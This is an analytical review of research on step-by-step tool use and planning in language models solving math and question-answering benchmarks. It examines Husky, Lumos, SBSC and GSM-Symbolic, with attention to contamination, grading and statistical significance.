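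Husky's results on tables and financial reports have the same baseline, and they include no chain-of-thought comparison with a stronger model of similar size. Husky scored about 76% to 78% on TabMWP, a set of word problems with small tables, compared with 72% for the best other agent. Its lead was smaller on the financial datasets. It scored 20% to 21% on FinQA, compared with 18.7% for the best other agent, and about 42% on TAT-QA, compared with 41%. On MultimodalQA, which combines tables with passages of text, one version of Husky beat the best other agent and two did not.

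The grading on FinQA was probably strict, since GPT-4 scored 33.0%, far less than an earlier GPT-4 had scored in Chen and colleagues' more lenient test. Specialized math and code models made little difference on the financial datasets. A version of Husky whose action generator and code, math and search models were all made from Llama 3 8B did slightly better on both, although its accuracy on MATH fell from 42.1% to 30.0%. Finding the right figures in a report may be harder than calculating with them, as Chen and colleagues' analysis of TAT-QA errors also suggested.

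Kim and colleagues also wrote HuskyQA, whose questions leave out a fact needed for the calculation, such as the area of Texas. The 13B version of Husky scored 25.0% and GPT-4o scored 26.0%, but Husky could look up the missing facts, while GPT-4o had to rely on memory.

### Husky against DeepSeekMath alone

The side experiment uses DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct instead of Tulu 2 to generate the chain of thought. The table shows accuracy in percent and labels each version of Husky by its action generator.

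| Task | Questions | Chain of thought | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 83.2 | 77.9 | 79.4 | 79.9 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 42.1 | 40.9 | 41.9 | 42.1 |
| DeepMind: algebra | 1,679 | 39.6 | 43.7 | 46.2 | 43.7 |
| DeepMind: basic math | 300 | 44.3 | 62.0 | 68.3 | 58.0 |
| DeepMind: calculus | 269 | 28.3 | 44.6 | 44.2 | 46.5 |
| DeepMind: multiplication and division | 446 | 64.1 | 86.8 | 78.0 | 83.9 |
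| DeepMind: number theory | 1,034 | 44.4 | 53.9 | 52.4 | 47.2 |
| MathQA: gain | 391 | 55.5 | 56.8 | 57.3 | 58.6 |
| MathQA: general | 777 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 55.6 | 53.8 |
| MathQA: geometry | 117 | 57.3 | 46.2 | 52.5 | 49.6 |
| MathQA: physics | 488 | 51.2 | 45.9 | 51.0 | 47.3 |
| MathQA: probability | 301 | 45.2 | 44.9 | 39.5 | 45.8 |

Chain of thought beats Husky by 3 to 5 points on GSM8K and matches or slightly beats it on MATH. Its true lead on MATH may be larger, because *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported 46.8% for the same model answering in text, nearly 5 points more than Kim and colleagues measured. The difference could come from the prompt or the grader, and a more lenient grader would probably have raised Husky's score too.

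Kim and colleagues suggest that Husky didn't win on two of the datasets because DeepSeekMath's developers had fine-tuned the model on a lot of GSM8K and MATH data in chain-of-thought format, which specialized it in answering those questions in text. On the unseen tasks, they found that stepwise execution did better on eight of ten subtasks. They conclude that solving simpler subproblems one at a time is often more accurate when a task is new to the model.

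Husky and the chain-of-thought baseline differ in more than step-by-step tool use. The baseline is a single model with 7 billion parameters. Husky has an action generator, a code expert and a general model as well as the math expert, and three of these four models were trained on GPT-4's solutions. Any of these differences could raise or lower Husky's score, whether or not working in steps helps.

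### Six, seven or eight subtasks out of ten

The count of eight is correct for the Llama 3 version of Husky, or for the best of the three versions on each subtask. The Llama 2 13B version wins seven and the Llama 2 7B version wins six. All three win the five DeepMind subtasks and MathQA's questions about gain, so their counts differ only because of the other four MathQA subtasks.

Some of these wins are also narrow. The Llama 3 version answered 418 general questions correctly, against 414 for chain of thought, and 138 probability questions, against 136. In physics, the 13B version lost by one question. The count gives these near-ties the same weight as multiplication and division, where the 7B version got 387 questions right and chain of thought got 286.

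Averages show the difference between the two datasets more clearly. Kim and colleagues report the unweighted mean of the five subtasks for each dataset. The table also gives the share of all questions each method answered correctly, calculated from the subtask scores and question counts.

| Accuracy (%) | Chain of thought | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, mean of subtasks | 44.1 | 58.2 | 57.9 | 55.8 |
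| DeepMind, all questions | 43.4 | 53.2 | 53.4 | 50.8 |
| MathQA, mean of subtasks | 52.5 | 49.1 | 51.2 | 51.0 |
| MathQA, all questions | 52.3 | 50.0 | 52.3 | 51.8 |

Husky outperforms chain of thought on only one of the two datasets of unseen tasks, DeepMind Mathematics. Its lead there is 12 to 14 points when every subtask counts equally and 7 to 10 when every question does. The lead is smaller by question because algebra accounts for 45% of the questions and shows one of the smallest gains. On MathQA, chain of thought leads by 1 to 3 points when subtasks count equally and by 0 to 2 when questions do.

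### How unfamiliar the unseen tasks were

Kim and colleagues did not train Husky on either dataset, but DeepSeekMath had earlier training. Shao and colleagues describe fine-tuning it on 776,000 examples, with solutions written as text, as programs or as a mixture of reasoning and tool calls. About 144,000 of these are chain-of-thought questions related to GSM8K and MATH, so the first part of the hypothesis is well founded. But Kim and colleagues also trained Husky on GSM8K and MATH, using nearly 14,000 solutions written by GPT-4, and its math expert started with whatever DeepSeekMath had learned. Both sides had some practice, so if familiarity explains the result, the amount or format of that practice must have mattered.

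The same list of training data includes two collections that overlap with the supposedly unseen tasks. The first is Līla, from which Kim and colleagues took all ten subtasks. Mishra, Finlayson and colleagues (2022) built Līla from 20 existing datasets, which they divided into 44 smaller ones, and added Python solutions to the questions. They also made Līla-OOD ("out of distribution"), which uses some datasets for training and others for testing, to measure how well models generalize. Shao and colleagues used the Līla-OOD training set.

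Mishra and colleagues sorted the datasets by area of mathematics, language, question format and background knowledge, and split them into training and held-out data separately for each criterion. Shao and colleagues don't specify which split they used. In the split by area of mathematics, seven of Husky's ten unseen subtasks are in the training data. Only DeepMind calculus and MathQA's geometry and probability questions are held out, and other splits include calculus and probability in the training data.

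If DeepSeekMath trained on those seven subtasks, the results don't fit the rule that unseen tasks favor working in steps. Husky won five or six of the seven, depending on the version, but only one or two of the three held-out subtasks. Chain of thought has its largest MathQA lead on geometry, the only subtask that no division puts on the training side. Three subtasks are too few to establish the opposite rule, and the geometry lead is roughly 6 to 13 questions out of 117.

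DeepSeekMath may also have seen some of the individual questions during fine-tuning, with programs as the solutions. Kim and colleagues enlarged the evaluation sets for DeepMind Mathematics and for MathQA's probability questions by combining Līla's training and test questions.

The second collection is MathInstruct, and Shao and colleagues used an unspecified subset of it. *MAmmoTH* (Yue, Qu and colleagues, 2023) compiled it from 13 datasets. It includes 25,000 MathQA problems with programs and 90,000 text solutions from AQuA, a large set of multiple-choice problems in the style of graduate admissions tests. The AQuA solutions matter because *MathQA* (2019) took its problems from AQuA.

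AQuA has 97,467 training problems and only 508 for validation and testing. Kim and colleagues evaluated models on 2,074 MathQA questions, so at least three-quarters of those questions must come from AQuA's training set. Most of that training set is in MathInstruct. If the subset included the AQuA problems, DeepSeekMath was probably trained on written solutions to many of the evaluation questions.

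GPT-4's scores make this more plausible. GPT-4 scored 92.0% on GSM8K and 52.9% on MATH, ahead of DeepSeekMath on both, but only 43.4% on MathQA, where DeepSeekMath scored 52.5%. DeepSeekMath, with 7 billion parameters, would be unlikely to beat GPT-4 by 9 points on MathQA unless its training had included either the questions or the kind of answer that the grader accepts.

MathQA is also unreliable for measuring small differences. *A Diverse Corpus for Evaluating and Developing English Math Word Problem Solvers* (2021) found that the annotated formula doesn't match the labeled answer in 27% of MathQA's problems. In a sample of 30 such mismatches, two-thirds had a wrong formula, and the rest had a faulty question or answer. If that sample is typical, about 9% of MathQA's problems have a faulty question or answer. Such errors could easily produce or hide a difference as small as chain of thought's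 lead of 0 to 3 points.

These facts better fit a narrower form of the hypothesis, that the format of the training examples could matter more than whether the model had seen the task at all. DeepSeekMath's chain of thought did well on GSM8K, MATH and MathQA, where the model had been trained on text solutions or very probably had. It did badly on DeepMind Mathematics, where the training examples from Līla would have been programs.

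### Computation as the simpler explanation

DeepMind Mathematics also differs from the other datasets in how little interpretation its questions require. One calculus question states the whole calculation. It defines g(y) = 9y⁴ + 25y² + 6 and s(d) = 1 − d⁴, sets x(t) = −g(t) + 6s(t), and asks for the third derivative of x(t). A model working in text has to combine the terms into −15t⁴ − 25t² and differentiate three times to reach −360t. Husky's interpreter loads SymPy, the algebra library that Program of Thoughts also used. Once the model has written the functions in code, SymPy can do the rest.

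A typical MathQA question, by contrast, takes more reasoning than arithmetic. In one example, a gardener plants two red and two white rosebushes in a row in random order, and the task is to find the probability that the middle two are red. The solver has to see that there are six possible color patterns and that only one of them fits, but the arithmetic is then trivial.

By the formula s × pⁿ, tools should help much more on the calculus question than on the rosebush one, whether or not the model has seen similar questions. Husky's results follow this pattern even within DeepMind Mathematics, where the gains were 14 to 23 points on multiplication and division and 16 to 18 on calculus, but 4 to 7 on algebra.

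The test with weaker math experts gives more direct evidence. With Tulu 2 as the math expert, Husky's accuracy fell from 49.1% to 17.6% on MathQA, but only from 58.2% to 49.1% on DeepMind Mathematics, still above the 44.1% that DeepSeekMath achieved in text. The code expert and the interpreter must have accounted for much of Husky's accuracy on the DeepMind questions. On MathQA, Husky relied heavily on a model reasoning in text, much as the chain of thought did. If breaking a problem into simpler parts were enough to improve accuracy, it should have improved on MathQA too.

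The answer format may also have added to the gain. Līla stores answers in Python notation, such as −180*sqrt(17) − 57, which is how SymPy prints them. A model reasoning in text is more likely to use ordinary mathematical notation, and it would lose points if the grader didn't treat the two notations as equivalent.

These results suggest that computation explains Husky's advantage more than unfamiliarity does, but they don't rule out an effect of training format, because the dataset with the heaviest computation is also the one that DeepSeekMath had probably practiced least in text. They also provide little evidence about the value of working step by step, because SymPy can find a third derivative just as well inside a single program, and the comparison had no single-program condition. On MATH, the only dataset with a result for another tool-using version of the same model, Shao and colleagues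 reported 57.4% when DeepSeekMath itself mixed reasoning with code, about 15 points above the best version of Husky.

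## Lumos: planning all steps at once or one at a time

Husky chooses each step after seeing the result of the last, and Kim and colleagues didn't train a version that plans everything in advance. Yin, Brahman and colleagues (2023) made that comparison with an earlier system, Lumos. In *Agent LUMOS*, they fine-tuned the same model for one-pass planning and for iterative planning, using the same training problems. They built on Llama 2, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and their best version solved 55% of GSM8K problems. That is far below current models, so the difference between the two versions is more useful here than the scores themselves.

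### Three modules and two ways to connect them

Lumos has a planning module, a grounding module and an execution module. The planning module is a fine-tuned language model that splits a problem into subgoals in plain language. The grounding module, a separately fine-tuned copy of the same model, turns the subgoals into tool calls. The execution module is ordinary software that runs the calls. For mathematics, it sends most of them to WolframAlpha, an online service that evaluates formulas and solves equations.

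In one example of the format, Peter takes $2 to a store, buys soda at $0.25 an ounce and leaves with $0.50. The first subgoal is to calculate the soda's cost, which becomes the call R1 = Calculator(2 − 0.5). The second is to find the number of ounces, which becomes R2 = Calculator(R1 / 0.25) and returns 6. The second call uses the label R1 for the first result, so the model doesn't have to copy 1.5 into it.

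In the one-pass version, each module runs once:

S = π_plan(T) = {s₁, …, sₙ}

A = π_ground(T, I, S)

T is the task description, and π_plan and π_ground are the planning and grounding modules. S is the full list of subgoals, s₁ to sₙ. I describes the available tools and the inputs they accept, and A is the resulting sequence of tool calls. The execution module runs the calls in order and takes the last result as the answer, so neither language model receives a result.

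The iterative version repeats a smaller cycle. At step t it computes

sₜ = π_plan(T, s₁, e₁, …, sₜ₋₁, eₜ₋₁)

Aₜ = π_ground(T, I, s₁, A₁, …, sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, sₜ)

Here sₜ is the new subgoal, Aₜ is the list of calls that carry it out, and eₜ is the result of running them. The planning module takes eₜ as input and either stops or generates another subgoal. The grounding module receives the earlier calls but not their results, so a result can affect the rest of the solution only by changing the next subgoal.

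To train both versions, Yin and colleagues had GPT-4 convert worked solutions from existing datasets into subgoals, calls and results, whereas for Husky GPT-4 had to solve the problems itself. The math examples came from nearly 20,000 problems in GSM8K, PRM800K and ASDiv. Because the training examples were based on reference solutions, the iterative version had little chance to practice recovering from a bad result. Yin and colleagues list the inability to replan as a limitation. Their comparison therefore tests whether seeing results helps a model choose the next step, but hardly tests whether it helps the model correct itself.

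### The same model trained four ways

The main comparison uses Llama 2 7B throughout. Besides the two versions of Lumos, Yin and colleagues trained one model to write a chain of thought and another to write both the subgoals and the tool calls. They tested the mathematical versions on GSM8K and on SVAMP, a set of 1,000 simple word problems kept out of training. The other two datasets test question answering. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions, such as whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar, and HotpotQA has questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles.

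| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | SVAMP | StrategyQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 40.4 | 52.2 | 58.3 | 22.1 |
| One model for subgoals and calls | 45.5 | 61.7 | 62.3 | 39.6 |
| Lumos, iterative | 47.1 | 63.6 | 65.7 | 45.9 |
| Lumos, one-pass | 50.5 | 65.5 | 60.6 | 39.2 |

One-pass planning did better on math word problems, and iterative planning did better on question answering. The math differences are small, about 45 of 1,319 questions on GSM8K and 19 of 1,000 on SVAMP, and either could plausibly be due to chance. But one-pass planning also leads in the 13-billion-parameter versions, by 55.4% to 51.9% on GSM8K and 69.3% to 66.3% on SVAMP. The HotpotQA gap is larger. The table counts an answer as correct if GPT-4 judged it equivalent to the reference, but the iterative version also leads under exact matching, by 29.4% to 24.9%.

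One-pass planning was also much faster. It took 102 seconds for 100 GSM8K problems, while iterative planning took 851. Despite the extra time, iterative planning got slightly fewer word problems right. On HotpotQA, one-pass planning took 556 seconds and iterative planning took 1,007.

### What the chain-of-thought comparison leaves out

Several differences could have contributed to the 10-point gap on GSM8K between chain of thought and one-pass Lumos, so the gap is limited evidence about the effect of tools. The chain-of-thought model had no calculator, while Lumos had WolframAlpha, a second 7-billion-parameter model, and a tool that used an OpenAI model to write code for operations such as sorting.

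Exact arithmetic probably doesn't explain the whole gap. By the formula s × pⁿ, a calculator should matter less on SVAMP, whose problems need only one or two operations, but the gap there is 13 points. Splitting a problem into subgoals may have helped the model set it up correctly, or the chain-of-thought model may have generalized less well to a dataset it wasn't trained on. Testing a chain-of-thought model with a calculator would have helped separate these explanations.

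The experiment also doesn't include a version of the same model that writes a single program. The closest result is for Code Llama 13B, which scored 36.1% on GSM8K and 60.0% on SVAMP by writing programs, but it didn't have Lumos's training.

Lumos also doesn't show how well either kind of planning works on unfamiliar mathematics. SVAMP was new to the model, but it consists of school word problems, a kind the model had already seen. Yin and colleagues tested only the iterative version on the tasks they call unseen, which were shopping on a simulated website and writing database queries in SQL. Scores on both tasks were higher after training on all four of Lumos's task types (mathematics, question answering, web browsing and questions about images) than after training on any one type. In mathematics, however, the 13-billion-parameter version scored slightly lower on GSM8K after mixed training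 (50.5%) than after training on mathematics alone (51.9%).

### Whether a result changes the next step

Yin and colleagues suggest that iterative planning helps only when a result can change what the model should do next. In one of their examples, James runs three sprints three times a week, and each sprint is 60 meters. A solver first finds that he runs nine sprints a week, then multiplies by 60 to get 540 meters. The second step would still be to multiply by 60 if the calculator had returned 10,000 for the first, because the question contains everything needed to plan the solution.

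Lumos contrasts the two versions using a question about what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The iterative version looked up the actress, Shirley Temple, and then wrote a subgoal about her position. The one-pass version had to write both subgoals before any search, and its second subgoal was about Madonna.

This is a reasonable interpretation, but they didn't test it directly, for example by hiding the results from the iterative planner. It also explains why seeing results wouldn't help on word problems, but not why it would lower accuracy. The iterative planner may do worse because it has to decide after every result whether to stop. The mathematical training examples average 4.75 turns, so an extra mistake in about 1.5% of turns would be enough to lower accuracy from 50.5% to 47.1%.

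The Madonna mistake was also avoidable. A one-pass plan could have asked for the position held by "the person in R1", just as the soda solution divides R1 by 0.25. The second step was as predictable as in the sprint problem, with only the name missing. The search would have required a different plan if, for example, it had found nothing or returned two actresses. Some of the gap on HotpotQA may therefore reflect a small model's difficulty in planning around a missing name.

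Results for GPT-3.5 in the same paper support this reading. In ReAct, a widely used iterative method, the model writes a thought, makes a tool call and receives the result before continuing. In ReWOO, the model writes all the calls in advance, with labels for the missing results, and composes an answer once the tools have run. ReWOO scored 42.4% on HotpotQA and 66.6% on StrategyQA, compared with 40.8% and 64.6% for ReAct. Under exact matching, however, ReAct scored higher on HotpotQA, at 32.4% to ReWOO's 30.4%, so neither method was clearly better at question answering.

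### ReAct, ReWOO and Chameleon with Husky's tools

When Kim and colleagues evaluated Husky, they ran both methods and Chameleon, another one-pass method, on a weaker model, Tulu 2 7B. All three agents had a few worked examples in the prompt and could use Husky's expert models as tools, but none was fine-tuned. HotpotQA scores here use exact matching.

| Accuracy (%) | ReAct (iterative) | ReWOO (one-pass) | Chameleon (one-pass) |
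|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.4 | 52.2 | 64.4 |
| MATH | 21.0 | 28.7 | 30.3 |
| DeepMind Mathematics | 27.8 | 53.7 | 41.9 |
| MathQA | 31.9 | 25.4 | 39.3 |
| HotpotQA | 24.4 | 22.1 | 24.8 |
| StrategyQA | 62.0 | 58.0 | 60.7 |

Chameleon beat ReAct on all four mathematical datasets, by 7 to 14 points, and Kim and colleagues took this as support for Lumos's finding. ReWOO beat ReAct by 26 points on DeepMind Mathematics and 8 on MATH, but scored 3 points lower on GSM8K and 6 or 7 lower on MathQA.

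The two one-pass methods differ by 12 points on GSM8K, so the timing of the plan can't be the only thing that matters. Chameleon's plan lists only which tools to use and in what order. In its original design, each tool's input is written later, when earlier results are available, which leaves some room to adapt. ReWOO's plan has to include the inputs too. The agents' prompts also differ, and a 7-billion-parameter model may follow one format better than another.

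On question answering, ReAct and Chameleon scored within about a point of each other, so the clear advantage of Lumos's iterative version on those datasets did not reappear.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Select-Then-Decompose*, compared the two kinds of planning on GPT-4o mini without tools. In the plan-first method, the model listed all the subtasks, then worked through them in text, one call at a time. In their version of ReAct, it chose each subtask after finishing the previous one.

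| Score | Plan first | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.5 | 91.6 | 93.5 |
| MATH, 617 hardest-level problems | 52.1 | 44.7 | 50.1 |
| HotpotQA | 63.0 | 53.3 | 63.2 |

Planning first beat ReAct in every comparison, including on HotpotQA, where Lumos had found the opposite. The difference fits Yin and colleagues' explanation, because Liu and colleagues put the relevant passages in the prompt. The model therefore had all the information at the start, much as it does with a word problem. Planning first also scored higher on DROP, with 75.3% against 70.5% for ReAct. DROP questions require adding, subtracting or comparing figures in a passage.

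On MATH, the plan-first method used about 10,500 tokens per problem, compared with 5,900 for ReAct and 890 for chain of thought. Lumos saved time by producing the whole plan and all its calls in two runs of a model, and that saving disappears if every step needs another run. A gain of 2 points over chain of thought would rarely justify using 12 times as many tokens.

With tools, the results depend on the task. In *Profile-Then-Reason*, Enabe (2026) tested a one-pass method that checks the finished run and allows one repair, using at most three model calls. It had more exact matches than ReAct in 16 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark. Enabe found it particularly effective on tasks that mainly involved retrieving information or breaking down a problem, while ReAct was better when success required a lot of adaptation along the way.

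Newer evidence also weakens the case for iterative planning in question answering. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) compared planning one step at a time with planning the whole task and replanning only when necessary. Across several models, neither approach was consistently more accurate on questions that required searching documents or databases of facts. Planning one step at a time was no more robust to noisy tool results, and it used far more tokens. Unlike one-pass Lumos, the full planner could revise its plan, so much of the benefit of iteration may come from revising the plan occasionally rather than reconsidering it after every call. According to the paper, step-by-step planning may still be better in exploratory or highly uncertain settings.

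A model can also write a plan and then adapt it. In *ToolMATH*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) turned worked solutions from MATH into small Python tools and compared ReAct with a version that writes a brief plan before it starts. They used 329 hard problems, grouped by how many steps depend on earlier ones. The plan raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in every group, by 6 to 23 points. It lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy on problems with up to five dependent steps and raised it on those with more.

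Choi and colleagues conclude that explicit planning helps most on long problems, but Llama 3 8B is an exception. On problems with eight or more dependent steps, its accuracy fell from 46% to 23% when it planned first. All the scores in that group are close to multiples of one-thirteenth, so the group probably contains 13 problems and the drop amounts to only three of them.

A better planning method could do little to improve the scores of the leading models in the same study. On the main set of about 7,700 problems, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 all scored between 98% and 99.2% when they had the right tools, and GPT-5 called a tool on only 3.9% of the problems.

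## Step-by-step coding on competition problems and on altered school problems

Lumos did no better on word problems when it was given each result before planning the next step, perhaps because those results rarely change what to do next. Competition problems are less predictable, and a solver may have to factor a number or work through a few small cases before knowing how to continue. *SBSC* (Singh, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) introduced a stepwise method for such problems that solved considerably more of them than a single program did. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026), the same method did slightly worse than a chain of thought on school problems with altered names and numbers.

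### How SBSC works through a problem

SBSC (step-by-step coding) uses one model and a Python interpreter. It needs no extra training, only a prompt with instructions and four worked examples. The model names a subtask, writes code for it and stops while the interpreter runs the code. The output is added to the text, and the model uses it to choose the next subtask. As in Husky, no values carry over from one piece of code to the next. The loop ends when the model writes an end marker and its answer, or after 15 turns.

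Singh and colleagues write turn i as

sᵢ ⊕ cᵢ ~ G(p ⊕ q ⊕ (s₁ ⊕ c₁ ⊕ o₁) ⊕ … ⊕ (sᵢ₋₁ ⊕ cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ oᵢ₋₁))

G is the model, p is the prompt, q is the question, and ⊕ joins pieces of text. Each earlier turn adds a subtask s, its code c and the output o. The model therefore has every earlier result in its input when it writes new code, whereas Lumos's grounding module received only the earlier calls. The prompt includes an instruction to correct the current step after an interpreter error rather than restart from step 1.

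One of the AIME problems asks how many ordered pairs of positive integers (m, n) satisfy m²n = 20²⁰. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved it in three steps:

1. It wrote code to set up the equation, but the code tried to import a function that SymPy didn't have. The interpreter returned an error, and the model switched to a function that exists and ran the step again.
2. It factored 20²⁰ into 2⁴⁰ × 5²⁰.
3. It used the two exponents to count the possible values of m, and the program printed 231, which is correct.

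Without the factorization, the same model wrote one program to try every m up to 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion. When the program timed out, the model wrote it again. The factorization cuts the search to a few hundred cases.

However, the code in step 3 is wrong. For n to be a whole number, m must equal 2ᵃ × 5ᵇ, with a between 0 and 20 and b between 0 and 10, which gives 21 × 11 = 231 possibilities. Claude's code allowed only even values of a and let b go up to 20, so it left out m = 2 and counted m = 5²⁰, for which n would be a fraction. The two mistakes happen to cancel, since 11 × 21 is also 231. Singh and colleagues present this solution as an example of SBSC handling the constraints properly, and any benchmark that checks only final answers would count it as solved. The import error produced a message that let the model repair it, but the counting mistakes produced only a normal-looking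 number, which the model accepted.

### Gains from execution and gains from steps

Singh and colleagues compared SBSC with chain-of-thought prompting, a single PAL-style program, and ToRA-style reasoning, in which the model reasons in text, writes one program for the whole problem and can try again if the program fails. Each method used four worked examples. The table shows results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged over three runs. AMC 12 is an easier American competition than AIME, while MathOdyssey and OlympiadBench contain olympiad-level problems.

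| Accuracy (%) | Chain of thought | Single program | ToRA-style | SBSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (330 problems) | 9.09 | 27.48 | 24.64 | 35.45 |
| MathOdyssey | 11.89 | 27.23 | 27.23 | 39.86 |
| AMC 12 (475 problems) | 31.16 | 35.79 | 38.59 | 49.33 |
| OlympiadBench (504 problems) | 39.35 | 41.07 | 47.69 | 53.31 |

On AIME, SBSC beat chain of thought by 26 points. Writing a single program accounted for 18 of those points, and working in steps added the other 8. With GPT-4o, the single program added 14 points and the steps 6, and with the open model DeepSeek-V2.5, 10 and 5. For each model, then, about 70% of the gain over chain of thought on AIME came from writing code and running it in Python.

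On OlympiadBench, by contrast, most of the gain came from coding in steps. A single program beat chain of thought by less than 2 points for Claude and trailed it by 0.1 points for GPT-4o, while SBSC beat the single program by 12 points for Claude and 7 for GPT-4o. One possible reason is that many AIME questions ask for a count or a remainder that a program can find by trying every case. Two of the four AIME examples in the prompt are solved this way. One program visits every point that a jumping frog can reach, and the other checks numbers in turn until it finds the 1,000th whose binary form contains exactly eight ones. If fewer OlympiadBench problems can be solved by this kind of search, an interpreter is of little use there until the model has found the right approach.

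The 8-point gain on AIME doesn't measure the value of steps alone. The single-program prompt allowed one attempt and no reasoning in text, whereas SBSC let the model write explanations, read error messages and continue for up to 15 turns. ToRA-style reasoning also allowed text and up to 15 turns. On OlympiadBench, it achieved just over half of SBSC's gain over the single program for Claude, so some of the apparent benefit of steps there probably came from text and retries. On AIME, it scored slightly lower than the single program, so text and retries can't explain the gain there.

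Another comparison suggests that the model needed intermediate results while solving the problem. Singh and colleagues had Claude list all the subproblems first and then write one program to solve them. It scored 25.45% on AIME, slightly lower than when it wrote a single program without listing the subproblems, and allowing 15 attempts did not change the score. Splitting the problem in advance was evidently not enough, which fits Yin and colleagues' explanation of their results with Lumos.

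SBSC scored 28% and ToRA-style reasoning scored 16% on the 163 AIME problems where both used SymPy, so access to better software doesn't explain the gain either.

### Repairs, turns and the token limit

Singh and colleagues tested the instruction to repair only the current step by removing it from the prompt. SBSC's score fell from 27 to 16 on three years of AIME problems and from 67 to 60 on AMC 12. The AIME scores have no stated unit but are probably problems solved out of 90, since SBSC scored about 30% on the same set elsewhere in the paper.

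Even without the instruction, the model still received error messages, so this test doesn't compare repairing errors with leaving them unrepaired. The model may have gone back to step 1 after an error and used up its turns. The method also seems sensitive to other details of the prompt. Removing the explanatory comments from the code in the worked examples lowered the AIME score from 27 to 19. The choice of examples mattered much less. Across nine random selections, the model solved between 26 and 30 of the 90 problems.

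SBSC took an average of 6.9 turns on AIME and 6.0 on AMC 12. It is expensive because the model rereads the whole history at every turn. With caching, which discounts repeated text, SBSC cost 3.75 cents per question, four times as much as chain of thought and six times as much as a single program. A majority vote over seven single programs cost about the same as one run of SBSC and scored 28.8% on AIME, almost 7 points below SBSC. Without caching, SBSC cost 14 times as much as a single program, so the seven programs would have cost about half as much as SBSC.

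Singh and colleagues also limited the model's output to 1,024 tokens. The limit seems to apply to each call, which would give chain of thought 1,024 tokens for the whole problem and SBSC 1,024 for each turn. In a sample of 50 AIME and AMC questions, chain of thought used 544 tokens on average and SBSC used 1,070. The chain-of-thought average was well below the limit, but the hardest problems could have reached it. GPT-5 averaged more than 28,000 tokens on a single power or root in Kreitner and colleagues' tests. The 9% for chain of thought therefore reflects short solutions from a 2024 model and isn't an upper limit on what reasoning in text can achieve.

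Newer models had already overtaken these results when the paper appeared. On the 90 recent AIME problems, OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini solved 39 and 44 with a chain of thought, while SBSC with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 28 on its first attempt. SBSC solved 52 problems in at least one of 25 attempts, but this measure, pass@25, assumes that someone can pick out the correct attempt. Geometry was the main weakness, with 23 of 32 problems unsolved after 25 attempts. Singh and colleagues attributed 21 of SBSC's failures to faulty reasoning and 7 to misunderstanding a figure or a spatial arrangement, and had no category for arithmetic errors.

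### Three kinds of unfamiliarity

AIME problems are hard, but Singh and colleagues took 11 years of past problems from a public website, so Claude may have seen many of them in training. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence for Kim and colleagues' claim that working in steps helps on new tasks. "New" can also mean several things, as a GSM8K problem about a phone call illustrates. A phone booth charges $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31.

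| Kind of unfamiliarity | Changed question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| New surface details | A hotel phone charges $0.70 a minute for 10 minutes, then $0.40. What does a 60-minute call cost? | $27 |
| New problem type | A call at the original prices cost $31. How long did it last? | 60 minutes |
| Greater difficulty | The price also falls to $0.30 after 25 minutes, and bills over $10 get 25% off. What does a 60-minute call cost? | $18 |

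A model that has memorized the original solution could fail on any of these questions, but for different reasons. New surface details leave the method unchanged, while a new problem type requires a different one, even if the arithmetic is no harder. A harder problem adds steps to a method the model may already have learned.

The harder version of the phone question comes from GSM-Symbolic, the benchmark that Ni used in 2026. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates, generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, and tested 25 models using chain-of-thought prompts. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B fell from 87.0% on the originals to 79.1% on the new versions, while GPT-4o barely changed, from 95.0% to 94.9%. Adding two clauses, as in the phone question, lowered accuracy much more, to 41.8% for Gemma and 88.0%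 for GPT-4o, although o1-preview still scored 94.0%.

When Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on questions with one extra clause, it did slightly better on new questions of that kind but worse on harder questions with two extra clauses. They suggested that models reproduce steps from their training data rather than reason logically, citing the lower scores on altered names and numbers as part of the evidence.

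### Whether altered details lower accuracy

That evidence is weaker than it first appeared. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated each model's accuracy on the original questions as exact, but they measured it on only 100 questions, so an accuracy of 87% has a standard error of more than 3 points. They acknowledge in an appendix that the drops in accuracy are not statistically significant under a test that critics consider more suitable.

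Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the experiment on 20 of the open models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The 50 versions of a template all need the same method, so a model that misunderstands one is likely to misunderstand others. Treating them as 50 independent questions would exaggerate the strength of the evidence. Długosz and colleagues instead used a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty:

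log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × altered + c × γ + u

Here, "altered" is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, u is the difficulty of the template, and γ measures the size of the numbers in the question as the sum of their base-10 logarithms. A question containing 16 and 2 has a γ of about 1.5, and replacing 16 with 1,600 raises it to about 3.5. The coefficient b measures the effect of altering a question after accounting for the template and the size of the numbers.

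Without the γ term, only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change in accuracy. The altered questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range didn't increase significantly. After accounting for the larger numbers, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

Długosz and colleagues also tried prompts that asked for a Python function, which an interpreter then ran. With these prompts, larger numbers no longer significantly affected the accuracy of any of the eight models. The clearest case was phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters), which did significantly worse on altered questions with both new text prompts but not with either code prompt. Much of its apparent fragility in reasoning was probably weak arithmetic.

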